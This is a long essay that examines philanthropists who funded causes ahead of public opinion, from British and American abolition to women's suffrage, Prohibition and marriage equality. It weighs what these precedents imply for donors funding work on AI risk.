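# Philanthropy that funded causes ahead of public opinion, from abolition to marriage equality, and what it implies for AI risk funders

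## What it means to fund a cause ahead of public opinion

Private donors have repeatedly paid for causes that most of their fellow citizens opposed or had never thought about. Same-sex marriage in the United States is a recent case. In March 1996, 27% of American adults thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages, and 68% thought it should not (Gallup 2026). Five years later the Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund, a California family foundation, gave $2.5 million to set up Freedom to Marry, an organisation devoted to winning marriage rights nationwide (Soskis 2018, *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality*). The Supreme Court made same-sex marriage legal in every state in 2015.

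Private donors also helped fund the abolition of slavery, lawsuits against racial segregation, the contraceptive pill and tobacco control, and most people now think those donors were right. Some defenders of people who fund work on AI risk (the danger that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, including through loss of human control) argue that these funders belong to the same tradition. Whether the record helps their case depends on what the public thought when donors gave the money and in what sense each cause later proved right. Calling a cause "unpopular" tends to obscure both questions.

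### Opposed, ignored, ranked low

A public can differ from a funder in three ways:

- It opposes a cause when it rejects the aim, as most Americans rejected same-sex marriage in 2001.
- It ignores a cause when it has no view of it. Few people can have held an opinion on "cooperative security", the approach to nuclear disarmament that two foundations paid scholars to study before Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which funded the securing of Soviet weapons.
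- It ranks a cause low when it accepts the aim but puts other matters first. Poverty overseas had that standing in the 1940s, on the account of Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring*, when the Rockefeller Foundation began paying scientists to breed better crops for poor countries.

Of these, opposition is the hardest to justify acting against. The funder is using wealth to defeat a judgement that people have actually made, and saying that the cause is good does little to justify this, because the majority disagrees. The funder can still argue that the majority has no right to decide the matter, of which slavery is the clearest example, or that the funding only pays for persuasion and leaves the decision with voters. A lawsuit that asks judges to overrule a majority needs the first argument, while the second can be enough for a ballot campaign.

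Where the public has no view, the objection is that a rich donor may set the agenda by framing the question, hiring the experts and paying for the draft policy before anyone else has looked at the issue. The donor isn't overriding public judgement, because there is none yet. The argument that fits this situation best is the political theorist Rob Reich's discovery argument, which holds that foundations are justified in a democracy because they pay for long-term experiments that the public can later adopt or reject. It also obliges funders to make the results public early enough for people to reject them.

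Funding a cause that the public supports but ranks low needs the least defence, because the funder is paying for more of something citizens already want. The only question left is whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Scott Alexander gives climate change as an example in Slate Star Codex's *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019). He roughly estimates that US federal spending aimed primarily at the problem averaged about $369 million a year, and notes that the Hewlett Foundation alone pledged $600 million in 2017. That pledge covered five years, however, so it averaged $120 million a year.

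A government's refusal to fund something doesn't necessarily mean the public opposes it. President Bush restricted federal money for embryonic stem-cell research in 2001, and private donors stepped in, which Slate Star Codex counts among the successes of billionaire giving. One of those donors, Pierre Omidyar, backed a California ballot initiative to pay for the research with state money, and a majority of voters approved it.

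The blog post *Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy* distinguishes two reasons people might want democratic control over money. They might think a democratic decision deserves respect in itself, or that democratic decisions tend to turn out well. A list of causes that proved right addresses only the second reason, since it shows that donors sometimes chose better than the public did but not that they had the right to choose. In response to the first reason, the post argues that Americans have in effect approved of private philanthropy because elected legislators chose to subsidise giving through the tax code. One commenter replied that decisions about a community ought to lie with the people in it. The post's argument seems sound for charity in general but weak for a campaign against majority opinion, because a voter who accepts the tax deduction has not accepted every use of it.

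### Three kinds of vindication

A cause is vindicated when people later reach a settled judgement that it was right. The judgement may be moral, for example that slavery was wrong. It may be legal, when a court or legislature adopts the position the funders paid to advance. Or it may be factual, when a claim turns out to be true, such as researchers' claim about the rate at which smoking kills.

Legal vindication is the easiest kind to date and the least secure. The United States wrote Prohibition into its Constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. Moral judgements can also shift, even when they seem largely settled. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts support for legal same-sex marriage at 65%, down from 71% in 2022 and 2023. Among Republicans, support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37%. Overall opinion is still about two to one in favour, but it would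 have been slightly premature to declare the question closed in 2022. Facts about mortality, by contrast, do not change with public opinion.

AI risk funders need to be vindicated on the facts. Almost everyone agrees that it would be bad for an AI system to kill or disempower humanity, but people disagree about how likely that is and whether the work donors fund makes it less likely. Abolition is therefore an awkward precedent, because both sides of that fight agreed that slavery existed. A December 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *An imagined comment exchange on EA Forum in 1858*, drew the parallel, and a commenter objected that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is "hardly a surefire thing", while slavery did visible harm to actual people. The commenter is right about this difference. An uncertain harm can still be worth paying to prevent,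 but the moral verdict on slavery is no evidence about the size of the AI risk.

Tobacco is a closer match to AI risk, though epidemiologists could count the deaths from smoking. If a funder correctly says that a catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance, nothing happens nine times in ten, and if the precautions work, nobody sees what they prevented. Nunn-Lugar has the same problem on a smaller scale, because officials can count the warheads they dismantled but not the thefts they prevented.

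### The argument from precedent

Funders themselves appeal to history. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and one of the main AI risk funders, defends "hits-based giving", backing long shots in the hope that a few large successes will make up for many failures. It says "History demonstrates its effectiveness", citing the pill and the Green Revolution, the crop-breeding programme that Rockefeller began. Under its old name, it named seven rooms in its San Francisco office after philanthropic "wins", including marriage equality and Nunn-Lugar. Open Philanthropy developed as an adviser to Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which expects many of its best ideas to meet "skepticism, perhaps even opposition" at first. In *Changing Hearts, Minds, and Laws* (2015), Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, concludes from abolition that "there is no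 cause too big for philanthropy".

Put together, with the missing step filled in, the argument runs:

1. Private funders backed causes that most of the public opposed, ignored or ranked low.
2. Those causes proved right.
3. Work on AI risk resembles those causes in the ways that matter.
4. So unpopularity is no objection to funding work on AI risk.

This reconstruction goes further than the funders' own statements. When Open Philanthropy set out hits-based giving in 2016, it said it would support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. That reasoning relies on the rare successes being large, and it is compatible with most unpopular causes being mistaken. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organisation, told Wiblin and Harris that philanthropy had changed the world "for the better and for the worse".

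Abolition, women's suffrage, civil-rights litigation, the pill, tobacco control and marriage equality are the evidence for premises 1 and 2. Premise 1 is less obvious than it seems, because the public may have been indifferent rather than hostile in some of these cases. Prohibition, eugenics, population control, the law and economics movement and drug decriminalisation count against premise 2, or at least complicate it. Private money backed all of them, and each was later repealed or condemned, or is still disputed. Premise 3 depends on what people have thought about AI since about 2000, when donors began to pay for work on its risks. Whether the conclusion follows from the premises depends on how the causes were chosen. All seven of Open Philanthropy's rooms commemorate successes, and we can't tell from a list made that way how often the same conduct failed, a problem statisticians call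 selection on the outcome.

The conclusion also has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that majority opposition does not by itself prove a cause wrong. Abolition shows this, and few critics of philanthropy would deny it. The strong reading is that a funder may give public disagreement no weight at all. Defending it would require knowing how often unpopular causes prove right and answering the objection that the decision was not the funder's to make. Much of the argument's appeal probably comes from proving the weak reading and then relying on the strong one.

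### Five questions for each case

The cases differ so much in period and subject that comparing them requires asking the same questions about each. Who funded the movement, and what share of its money did they provide? What did the public think when private funders first gave the cause substantial money (the "entry point")? What did the money pay for? When did public opinion and the law change? What would have happened without the funding?

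A foundation is a legal body that holds a donor's money, usually as an invested endowment, and gives it away in grants. US law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. Foundations and ordinary charities fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct gifts to these organizations from taxable income. In exchange, the law limits how much charities can lobby, comes close to banning lobbying by private foundations, and forbids both to campaign for candidates. Advocacy groups under section 501(c)(4) may lobby freely and take some part in elections, but their donors get no charitable deduction. Campaigns often use both forms. Soskis cites Freedom to Marry's own account that it raised roughly 80% of its money for 501(c)(3) purposes and 20% for 501(c)(4) purposes. Taxpayers also have a stake in deductible gifts, since part of the money would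 otherwise have gone to the treasury.

A large gift may still be a small share of the resources a movement used. Accounts rarely include the monetary value of volunteers' time or lawyers' pro bono work. Soskis thinks historians of the marriage campaign have neglected the lawyers' contribution.

It can also be hard to date when a funder took up a cause. The Haas, Jr. Fund's *Winding Down Our LGBT Program* puts the fund's commitment to the cause in 2000, when a majority of Americans opposed it. The fund's *Marriage Equality Timeline* dates the $2.5 million to 2002, while Soskis gives 2001. The discrepancy hardly matters here, because support was far short of a majority throughout, but it would matter a great deal for a cause on which opinion turned within a year or two.

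A ten-point gap between two polls may reflect differences in the questionnaire more than differences in public opinion. In 2004 Gallup found 33% support for same-sex marriage in early March, 42% in early May and 32% in July. In May, interviewers asked other questions about gay rights first and worded the marriage question slightly differently.

Before George Gallup and others began regular scientific polling in the 1930s, historians have to infer opinion from what people did, and each kind of evidence leans its own way:

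- Petitions record how many people cared enough to sign, and leave out everyone who disagreed or did not care.
- Referendums come closest to a poll, but only of those who could vote. When American states voted on women's suffrage, the voters were nearly always men.
- Votes in a legislature reflect the rules of representation as well as opinion. Until the Civil War the US Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population towards the seats of the states that enslaved them.
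- Mobs are evidence of how strongly some people felt, and poor evidence of how many. Opponents of Arthur and Lewis Tappan, New York merchants who paid for much abolitionist work, burned their possessions and tried to kill them, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable. That establishes fierce hostility and tolerance of it by some neighbours, but not a percentage.

How much justification a grant needs depends partly on what it pays for. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky distinguished paying people to develop new policy ideas from funding elections, and added grassroots organising and think tanks that broker agreements. Lawsuits and laboratory research belong on the list too. Some of these work by changing people's minds, but others, especially litigation, can succeed even if most people don't change theirs.

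Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% to 35% between 1996 and 1999, before the Haas grant, so the grant cannot explain that part of the rise. Soskis takes the slow early increase as a sign of broader cultural forces.

The hardest question is what would have happened without the funding, and funders' own histories are least reliable on this point. Soskis thinks it unlikely that the marriage campaign would have achieved so much so quickly without private money, but he calls whether it would eventually have won a more difficult question. Without funding, the most likely outcome is often a later victory, and how much the delay matters depends on who has to wait. A decade's delay in ending slavery meant another decade of slavery for millions of people. Soskis was writing for Open Philanthropy, which had its own reasons to hope that philanthropy works, but he still warned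 that it is easy to start from a success and reason backwards to a tidy story about what caused it.

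## Abolition, 1787 to 1865

### Britain: donors ahead of Parliament

Twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded the Society for the Abolition of the Slave Trade in London in May 1787. The Quakers were a Protestant sect of about 50,000 people, the wealthiest per head in Britain, and since 1774 they had expelled members who persisted in slave trading. Jones (1998), in *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*, finds that Quaker money often saved the campaign from bankruptcy. The campaign was cheap. Subscriptions came to about £240 in the society's first two weeks, nearly £1,400 by January 1788 and more than £2,200 by July 1789, the last of which Jones puts at £176,000 in 1990s money.

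Most gifts were small, typically a subscription of one guinea, or about £80 on Jones's conversion. Even that probably shut out most working people, although one workers' mutual-aid club near Manchester pooled its members' money to give three guineas. Women made up about a tenth of the listed subscribers, and almost a quarter in Manchester. The society spent most of the money on printing. By August 1788 it had produced nearly 77,000 copies of pamphlets and reports for a little over £1,100.

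When these donors started, more of the public ignored the slave trade than defended it. Quakers had sent 11,000 copies of an earlier pamphlet around the country without starting a general discussion. In October 1787 Thomas Cooper, a Manchester radical, complained in a newspaper letter that only Quakers had subscribed to the cause. Two months later Manchester petitioned Parliament, and its committee spent almost £130 advertising the petition in newspapers across England, Scotland and Ireland. More than 100 petitions followed in 1788.

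The House of Commons received 519 petitions in 1792. It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade* counts 185 of them from Scotland. The historian Seymour Drescher estimated that 390,000 people signed, extrapolating from the 44 petitions with surviving totals. Jones thinks this slightly high, while Oldfield (1998), in *Popular politics and British anti-slavery*, gives 400,000. Great Britain had about ten million people and women did not sign, so if each signer signed once, about one man in six signed. One Manchester petition carried 10,639 names, more than a fifth of the town, according to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*.

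Parliament moved much more slowly. The Commons rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88 in 1791. In 1792 it agreed to abolish the trade gradually, with no fixed date, and the trade stayed legal until 1807. The donors were therefore ahead of the public by months and ahead of Parliament by twenty years. Opposition was fierce in the slave ports, where people's wages depended on the trade. Liverpool's corporation gave £100 to a priest who had defended slavery from scripture, and *The Breakthrough 1787–92* cites a letter in which a mayor reported that the town's carpenters had discussed pulling down abolitionists' houses. Still, the West India lobby of planters and merchants presented no counter-petitions in 1792.

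The committee can more fairly be accused of setting the agenda than of overriding majority opinion, but it worked in the open. It printed its case, published lists of its subscribers and let people decide whether to sign petitions.

Historians disagree about how much the London money explains. Drescher argues that Manchester launched mass petitioning and converted a previously low-key London lobby, while Oldfield gives London more of the credit. Jones thinks the Quaker network first brought the argument to Manchester. This seems the most persuasive reading, since Manchester's writers drew on extracts that Quakers had been placing in newspapers since 1783. But money doesn't explain the speed of the response. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people gave up West Indian sugar in 1791 and 1792, and nobody paid them to. Eric Williams had earlier argued, in *Capitalism and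 Slavery* (1944), that economic change mattered more than humanitarian feeling, which would make the donors even less important.

An act of 1833 ended slavery itself in most of the empire, with forced "apprenticeship" until 1838. Parliament paid slave-owners £20 million in compensation.

### The Colonization Society

In the 1820s, the American Colonization Society was a respectable place for Americans who disliked slavery to give money. Founded in the winter of 1816 to 1817, it proposed to settle free Black Americans and freed slaves in Africa. James Madison and Henry Clay supported it, and federal money helped it found the colony that became Liberia. Gerrit Smith, a landowner in upstate New York who later became one of abolition's largest donors, gave the society $9,000 between 1828 and 1835. William Lloyd Garrison, later the country's best-known abolitionist editor, also supported it at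 first.

The scheme appealed to people who wanted slavery to end without conflict. Its advocates argued that owners would free more slaves if the freed people then left. Some Black leaders backed it at first, but Holcomb's *The Abolitionist Movement* describes how many abolitionists came to see the society as anti-Black rather than anti-slavery. David Walker, a free Black writer from North Carolina, called colonization a white supremacist hoax. The scheme was also far too small to end slavery. The society and its state branches sent fewer than 15,000 people to Liberia before the Civil War, while the enslaved population grew from about 1.5 million in 1820 to almost 4 million in 1860.

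A donor who deferred to respectable opinion in 1825 would have funded the wrong organisation, one that promoted colonization. This supports the claim that popularity is a poor guide. It also weakens the case for trusting donors' foresight, because the donors who made this mistake were often the same people now praised for being ahead of their time, and they did not recognise it on their own. Holcomb traces the demand for immediate abolition to the movement against colonization, which Black activists led. The people whom the donors proposed to move understood what was wrong with the plan before the donors did.

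### The Tappans and a hostile public

In December 1833 Arthur and Lewis Tappan, evangelical brothers who had made their money importing silk, joined Garrison and delegates from state and local societies in Philadelphia to found the American Anti-Slavery Society. It called for immediate emancipation, without compensating owners or sending anyone to Africa.

The gap between funder and public was about as wide here as in any case in this history. Holcomb writes that abolitionism became a mainstream movement in Britain, while American abolitionists never lost their reputation as a troublemaking minority. Most white Northerners did not want to own slaves, but they also did not want to live beside free Black people as equals, break up the Union, or ruin the cotton trade on which New York's merchants and New England's mills depended.

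According to Philanthropy Roundtable, when the mob targeted the Tappans in July 1834, Arthur barricaded himself and his friends inside one of the family stores with guns. Lewis left his wrecked house unrepaired as a "silent anti-slavery preacher" to the crowds who came to see it.

### The postal campaign of 1835

Elizur Wright, the society's secretary, then proposed posting anti-slavery literature to the South in bulk. Lewis Tappan took over the publications committee and set a target of $30,000, which is roughly a million dollars at today's prices. Time's extract from J. D. Dickey's *The Republic of Violence* (2022) describes how it worked:

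- The society revamped four periodicals. *The Slave's Friend* was for children, and even that one carried pictures of people in chains being whipped.
- Steam presses, then a new and cheap technology, were to print 25,000 to 50,000 copies a week.
- Volunteers looked up the names and addresses of ministers, politicians, businessmen and other prominent people. Nobody on the list had asked for the material.
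- The society posted 175,000 copies from New York in five weeks in the late summer of 1835, and more than a million pieces in all.

The steamship Columbia brought a load of abolitionist papers to Charleston, South Carolina, on 29 July. That night a group of men forced open a window of the post office and took the sacks. The next night they burned the papers, along with effigies of leading abolitionists, in front of a crowd that Dickey puts at 3,000. The historian Richard John, in Bunk's *How Much Is Too Much*, puts it at 2,000, about a seventh of the city's white population. Even at the lower estimate, the crowd was too large to be a fringe group.

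When Charleston's postmaster asked Postmaster General Amos Kendall what to do, Kendall told him to use his own judgement, because postal officials owed an obligation to the law but "a higher one to the communities in which we live". President Andrew Jackson asked Congress for "severe penalties" for posting material meant to incite slaves to revolt. The Senate declined to pass such a law, as Library of America's *From American Antislavery Writings* (2016) recounts, but local postmasters took the papers out of the mail anyway. The American Anti-Slavery Society replied in a circular that the policy would create "ten thousand censors of the Press", as quoted in Cowan's *Autograph Letter, signed on Printed Circular of the American Anti-Slavery Society*.

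Southern towns offered rewards for the Tappans. A rally in Norfolk, Virginia, promised $50,000 for Arthur, dead or alive. New Orleans set a bounty of $20,000, which appears on a sign in an 1835 print held by the Library of Congress, *New method of assorting the mail, as practised by Southern slave-holders*. Southern shopkeepers boycotted the family firm. New York bankers and merchants begged the brothers to stop before the whole city lost its Southern trade, but Arthur said he would be hanged first.

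The Tappans had chosen their own risk, but other people suffered for the campaign as well. Vigilance committees searched the homes of Black Southerners for abolitionist papers, and mobs or courts in South Carolina and Georgia put several white people to death for "association with Negroes". A funder who expects a backlash ought to ask who it will hurt. In 1835 it mostly hurt people far from New York who had no say in the plan.

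### Who paid

*Abolitionist Numbers*, from Reading Garrison's Letters, cites a letter by Garrison that gives the society's accounts for the year to May 1838. The society took in $43,000, spent more than $45,000, printed 646,000 publications and kept 38 travelling agents in the field. Those totals don't separate the Tappans' donations from small ones, so any percentage for the brothers' share would be a guess. Arthur Tappan's silk firm stopped paying its creditors in May 1837, during that year's financial panic, yet the society still raised $43,000 over the next twelve months, so by then its income can't have depended on him alone. It probably depended on him much more in the society's first two years.

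Even so, donations to the society fell after the panic, according to the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *American Anti-Slavery Society*. In 1840 the organisation split over Garrison's leadership, the role of women and whether to form a political party. The Tappans thought that tying women's rights to abolition would make the cause fail, and they left with about 300 supporters to set up a rival society. Garrison kept the original society's name, and state and local societies did most of the movement's work from then on.

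Those local groups raised money with little help from rich men. In 1834 Maria Weston Chapman held the first Boston anti-slavery fair in her parlour and took in $300, according to Bunk's *Women's Work*. Boston Public Library's *The Anti-slavery Fair* notes that the society behind it had Black and white members and that its fairs supported the Massachusetts branch. The eleventh fair, ten years later, opened on Christmas Eve and advertised presents "elsewhere unattainable", and the fairs came to sell everything from needlework to Parisian dresses, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Women's Work* (2024). The historian Eric Foner, quoted in Whitacre's *Raising Money through Fairs* (2015), calls the fairs "a staple of the movement". In Rochester, New York, a society with nineteen members held one every year for more than a decade.

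Black Americans paid for much of the early abolitionist press. James Forten, a wealthy Black sailmaker in Philadelphia, sent Garrison money for 27 subscriptions to *The Liberator* before its first issue in 1831, and Black readers made up most of its subscribers in its first years. Later, Black lecturers who had escaped slavery toured Britain and Ireland and raised money to buy other people's freedom.

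Philanthropy Roundtable repeats an estimate that the American Anti-Slavery Society had 250,000 members by 1838, which is probably too high. The society's annual report for 1837 listed 1,006 local societies, and The Liberator Files' *Anti-Slavery Societies* reproduces a count of 55,790 members in the 607 that sent in numbers, or about 92 each. At that average, the 1,350 societies of 1838 would have had about 124,000 members, which is much closer to the total of just over 100,000 that the Papers of Abraham Lincoln give for 1840. Either total was large for a cause with rewards offered for its leaders' capture, but less than 1% of the population.

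### Gerrit Smith and the Secret Six

Philanthropy Roundtable names Smith among the major donors who financed the society's creation in 1833. That date looks early, since he kept giving to the Colonization Society until the end of 1835. That October he watched a mob break up an abolitionist convention in Utica, New York, and invited the delegates to finish their meeting in his home village. He explained in a letter, *Gerrit Smith to Reverend Ralph Randolph*, that he had changed allegiance because attacks on abolitionists had made their society the rallying point for free discussion, and that right would fall if the society did.

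Smith's admirers often say that he gave away $8 million over his life, and that this equals about a billion dollars today. A few hundred million is a better figure for what the money could buy. American consumer prices have risen about fortyfold since 1850, so $8 million then would buy what roughly $320 million buys now. Comparing the gifts with average incomes, to account for how much poorer the country was, gives more than $6 billion, because output per person is around 800 times its 1850 level before adjusting for inflation, so neither ordinary conversion produces a billion. Abolition got only part of the total, which also covers land and other causes. Smith offered 120,000 acres, much of it poor farmland in the Adirondack mountains, to 3,000 Black New Yorkers, partly so that they could meet the property requirement that the state imposed on Black voters.

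John Brown, a failed wool merchant who believed God had called him to destroy slavery, came to Smith in 1848 and offered to live among those settlers and teach them to farm. In 1858 Brown told Smith and five Massachusetts men, who were financing him, that he meant to set up a base in the Virginia mountains and draw slaves to it by force. The five were the manufacturer George Luther Stearns, the physician Samuel Gridley Howe, the ministers Theodore Parker and Thomas Wentworth Higginson, and the schoolteacher Franklin Sanborn. Writers later called the group the Secret Six. When a former associate threatened to expose the plan, most of them made Brown postpone it. Smith then said he would rather not know the details, and the group kept funding Brown.

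Brown and 21 followers seized the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry, Virginia, in October 1859. The first person they killed was Heyward Shepherd, a free Black railway porter. No slave uprising followed, marines captured Brown within two days, and Virginia hanged him in December. Many of his rifles had come from a Massachusetts committee that had bought them to arm anti-slavery settlers in Kansas. Smith entered an asylum and for years denied having known what Brown intended. Howe, Stearns and Sanborn fled to Canada for a time, while Higginson stayed and admitted his part.

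People who cite abolition as a precedent seldom mention these donors. They were as right about slavery as the Tappans were. But they paid for an armed attack, which they concealed from the public and partly from themselves, and the fact that slavery was later judged wrong doesn't settle whether they were justified. Some people think they were, because slavery was itself a system of daily violence that no vote seemed likely to end. But Reich's discovery argument can't cover a project that its funders needed to keep secret.

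### Did the agitation free anyone?

Slavery ended in the United States because the North won the Civil War, and the Thirteenth Amendment then abolished it in 1865. Crediting the donors requires showing that their money helped bring that about.

The revisionist historians of the 1940s thought abolitionist agitation helped cause the Civil War, and they faulted the abolitionists for it. James G. Randall wrote of a "blundering generation" that stumbled into a needless war, and Avery Craven, in *The Coming of the Civil War* (1942), blamed zealots on both sides for turning a manageable dispute into a moral absolute. PBS SoCal's *Burning Abolitionist Literature* similarly argues that the postal campaign "triggered a wave of repression" instead of ending slavery. Literary Hub's *Racists politicized the US postal system when they burned abolitionist literature* cites the historian Jennifer Mercieca,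 who finds that many Southern landowners took the mailings as an attack on their community's norms.

The mailings certainly enraged the South, but it is much less clear that they changed its course. Nat Turner's rebellion killed nearly sixty white people in Virginia in 1831. That winter the state's legislature debated gradual emancipation and rejected it, more than a year before the American Anti-Slavery Society existed. David Walker's *Appeal*, which urged slaves to resist by force if necessary, had reached the South in 1829 without any help from the Tappans. Cotton was also making slaveholders rich. The revisionists' argument depends on slavery already being in decline, and the census figures indicate that it was not.

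Russel Nye argued for the opposite effect in *Fettered Freedom* (1949). Southern censorship of the mail, and the "gag rule" by which the House of Representatives refused from 1836 to consider anti-slavery petitions, persuaded Northerners who cared little about slaves that slavery threatened their own rights. Philanthropy Roundtable agrees that the violence helped turn Northern churchgoers against slavery. Smith's letter is good first-hand evidence for this, and so is the number of people who signed petitions. Garrison reported that petitions to the House for ending slavery in the District of Columbia gathered 414,471 signatures in a single year, 1837 to 1838, nearly half of them women's. There were fewer signers than signatures, because one person could sign several petitions.

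The growth of the local societies is only limited evidence that the Charleston bonfire won converts. There were about 200 societies by 1835 and about 527 in the list attached to the annual report of May 1836, in the Mississippi Department of Archives and History's *Stone Collection*. This increase is consistent with a backlash against the bonfire, but the number had already been climbing steeply and the society was sending out paid agents to found new branches, so the effects of the backlash and the recruiting cannot be separated.

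Most Northern voters never voted for abolition before the Civil War. The Liberty Party, which abolitionists set up in 1840, won about 7,000 of the 2.4 million votes in that year's presidential election and about 2% in 1844. Abraham Lincoln won in 1860 with 40%, on a platform of keeping slavery out of the western territories and leaving it alone where it already existed. Holcomb describes the organised movement as "eclipsed" in the 1850s by the political crisis over the territories. That crisis grew out of the Mexican War and the Kansas-Nebraska Act more than out of anything donors had paid for.

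Manisha Sinha's *The Slave's Cause* (2016) gives abolitionists far more credit than this, but shifts that credit away from the wealthy patrons. Sinha describes the movement as interracial from the start and guided by the resistance of enslaved people, especially those whose escapes forced Northerners to decide whether to send them back. Donors paid for printing, lawyers and lecture halls. The Tappans helped to fund the defence of the captives who had seized the slave ship Amistad, and the Supreme Court freed them in 1841. On this evidence, the money was useful, and sometimes decisive for particular people, but it was not the cause of emancipation.

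If the revisionists were right that abolitionist agitation hardened the South and hastened secession, then it also hastened emancipation, a point they didn't dwell on. Had the South stayed in the Union, its states could have kept slavery for as long as they wanted, because Congress had no power to end it there. Cuba ended slavery in 1886 and Brazil in 1888, and neither had a slave economy as large as the American one. A similar date for the United States would have meant some twenty more years of slavery. But the war that ended it sooner killed at least 620,000 people. The Tappans had wanted neither prolonged slavery nor war. They wrongly expected to persuade slaveholders that they were sinning.

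The best estimate is probably that funded agitation brought emancipation forward by some years, mainly by provoking Southern leaders into demands that the North would not accept, and that it did little to convert a majority to abolition. Historians could reasonably put the effect higher or close to nothing. Even if the funding did hasten emancipation, it did so through a backlash the donors had not planned and a war they could not have controlled.

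## Women's suffrage, Prohibition and eugenics, 1890s to 1939

In *Reversal of Fortune*, the economist Ranjit Dighe writes that many nineteenth-century Protestants regarded abolition and temperance, the campaign against alcohol, as the two great crusades of their age. After slavery ended, wealthy American reformers funded temperance, votes for women and, from 1910, eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Nearly everyone now agrees that women should have the vote. The United States repealed Prohibition after thirteen years, and most people who know what eugenicists did now condemn eugenics.

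The donors came from the same small class, and some gave to more than one of these causes, so knowing who funded a cause would not have shown whether it would last. John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, supported both the Anti-Saloon League and the Eugenics Record Office.

### Votes for women

Carrie Chapman Catt, who led the National American Woman Suffrage Association, later counted 56 state referendums in which men voted on women's suffrage, and suffragists lost most of them. Women's views are harder to determine. In 1895 Massachusetts let women take part in a non-binding referendum on suffrage. About 23,000 women voted, fewer than one in twenty of those eligible, and nearly all voted yes. Most men opposed the cause, and many women seem to have ignored it or considered it a low priority.

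Alva Belmont, a New York society figure who had divorced a Vanderbilt, began giving large sums in 1909, when only four western states let women vote on equal terms. The historian Joan Marie Johnson told Suffrage and the Media that Belmont paid for the national suffrage association to move from Warren, Ohio, to New York City, where it could hire publicists. Johnson's *Funding Feminism* (2017), the main study of the movement's donors, covers the resentment their power caused and has a chapter called "Dictating with Dollars". Belmont took her money elsewhere when she disagreed with an organisation about strategy, according to the New York Journal of Books review of *Funding Feminism*.

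Belmont ended up at the National Woman's Party, which picketed the White House. Johnson (2017), in *November 6, 1917*, calculates that she and Mary Burnham gave about $115,000 of the $560,000 the party raised between 1913 and 1920. A donor who provides that much of an organisation's income can expect a say in its tactics. But the party's rivalry with the older suffrage association may have helped the cause, because the association had been giving its congressional lobbyists a budget of ten dollars and now had to compete.

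New York's men rejected women's suffrage in 1915 by about 748,000 votes to 553,000. Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania also voted no that autumn. Two years later New York approved it by 703,129 to 600,776, raising support from about 43% to 54%. Suffragists raised more than $400,000 for the second campaign, and Johnson finds that 38 donors gave nearly three-quarters of it. About half of the 38 were women, and individual donors gave as much as $17,000. Philanthropy Women gives a total of $682,500 for the second campaign, which may include money that other branches raised.

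The money probably explains only part of the change. The United States had entered the First World War in April 1917, and suffragists could point to women's war work. Tammany Hall, the Democratic machine that controlled much of New York City's politics, had also dropped its opposition, and almost all of the winning margin came from the city.

The largest gift came from Miriam Leslie, a magazine publisher who used her late husband's name, Frank Leslie. She died in 1914 and left her whole estate to Catt to spend on suffrage as she saw fit. Relatives contested the will. Johnson (2017), in *New Yorker Mrs. Frank Leslie's Million Dollar Gift to Women's Suffrage*, reports that lawyers, taxes and rival claims reduced $1,737,478 to $977,875. Catt kept the money in a separate commission under her own control, and spent it on several things:

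- Publicity was the largest expense. Twenty-five journalists and publicists filled a floor of the New York headquarters and sent out daily press releases, photographs, cartoons and ready-to-print pages.
- A new magazine, the *Woman Citizen*, cost about $75,000 in its first year and earned $25,000. The commission paid the difference.
- Lobbying in Washington cost the commission and the national association about $20,000 a year, and the commission also rented a house where the lobbyists lived and worked.
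- New York's 1917 campaign received $25,000, a small share of what it raised.

The bequest also let Catt stop funding one state referendum after another and concentrate on a federal amendment, which needed approval from Congress and state legislatures but no further popular votes. Her plan therefore bypassed voters who had repeatedly rejected women's suffrage. This is easier to defend than most ways of bypassing a majority, because the electorate excluded the women whose rights it was deciding.

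Johnson calls the bequest indispensable to the Nineteenth Amendment, and Philanthropy Roundtable goes further, claiming that suffrage would not have happened without a handful of wealthy donors. The second claim is too strong. Seven more western states had given women the vote by the end of 1914, before Catt had any of Leslie's money, and Britain, Canada and Germany enfranchised women in 1918 without it. The case that the money sped up the amendment is much stronger. The House of Representatives passed the amendment in January 1918 with almost no votes to spare, and the legislature of Tennessee, the last state needed, ratified it by a single vote in August 1920. A national campaign with less money could easily have fallen short that year. We can't know how long the delay would have lasted, though French women waited until 1944. Even after the amendment was ratified, most Black women in the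 South could not vote until the 1960s.

### Rockefeller and the Anti-Saloon League

Rockefeller grew up in a strict Baptist household and never drank. In 1894 he gave $2,000 to the Ohio Anti-Saloon League, which a minister had founded the year before, and Dighe thinks this was enough to keep it going through a depression. The League then spread across the country through the churches. By 1900 it relied mainly on small donations. Rockefeller gave $183,426 over the next fifteen years, mostly to New York and Ohio, where he had large business interests.

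Some of the giving was openly commercial. In 1913 workers went on strike at the Rockefeller-owned Colorado Fuel & Iron Company, and the following April several strikers, two women and eleven children died in the Ludlow Massacre. Within weeks Rockefeller was paying for a campaign to make Colorado dry, hoping for a more orderly workforce. Employers who wanted sober miners and reformers who thought drink ruined families could fund the same referendum, which passed. John D. Rockefeller Jr. later wrote that keeping the state's prohibition law mattered to Colorado and "to father's financial interests".

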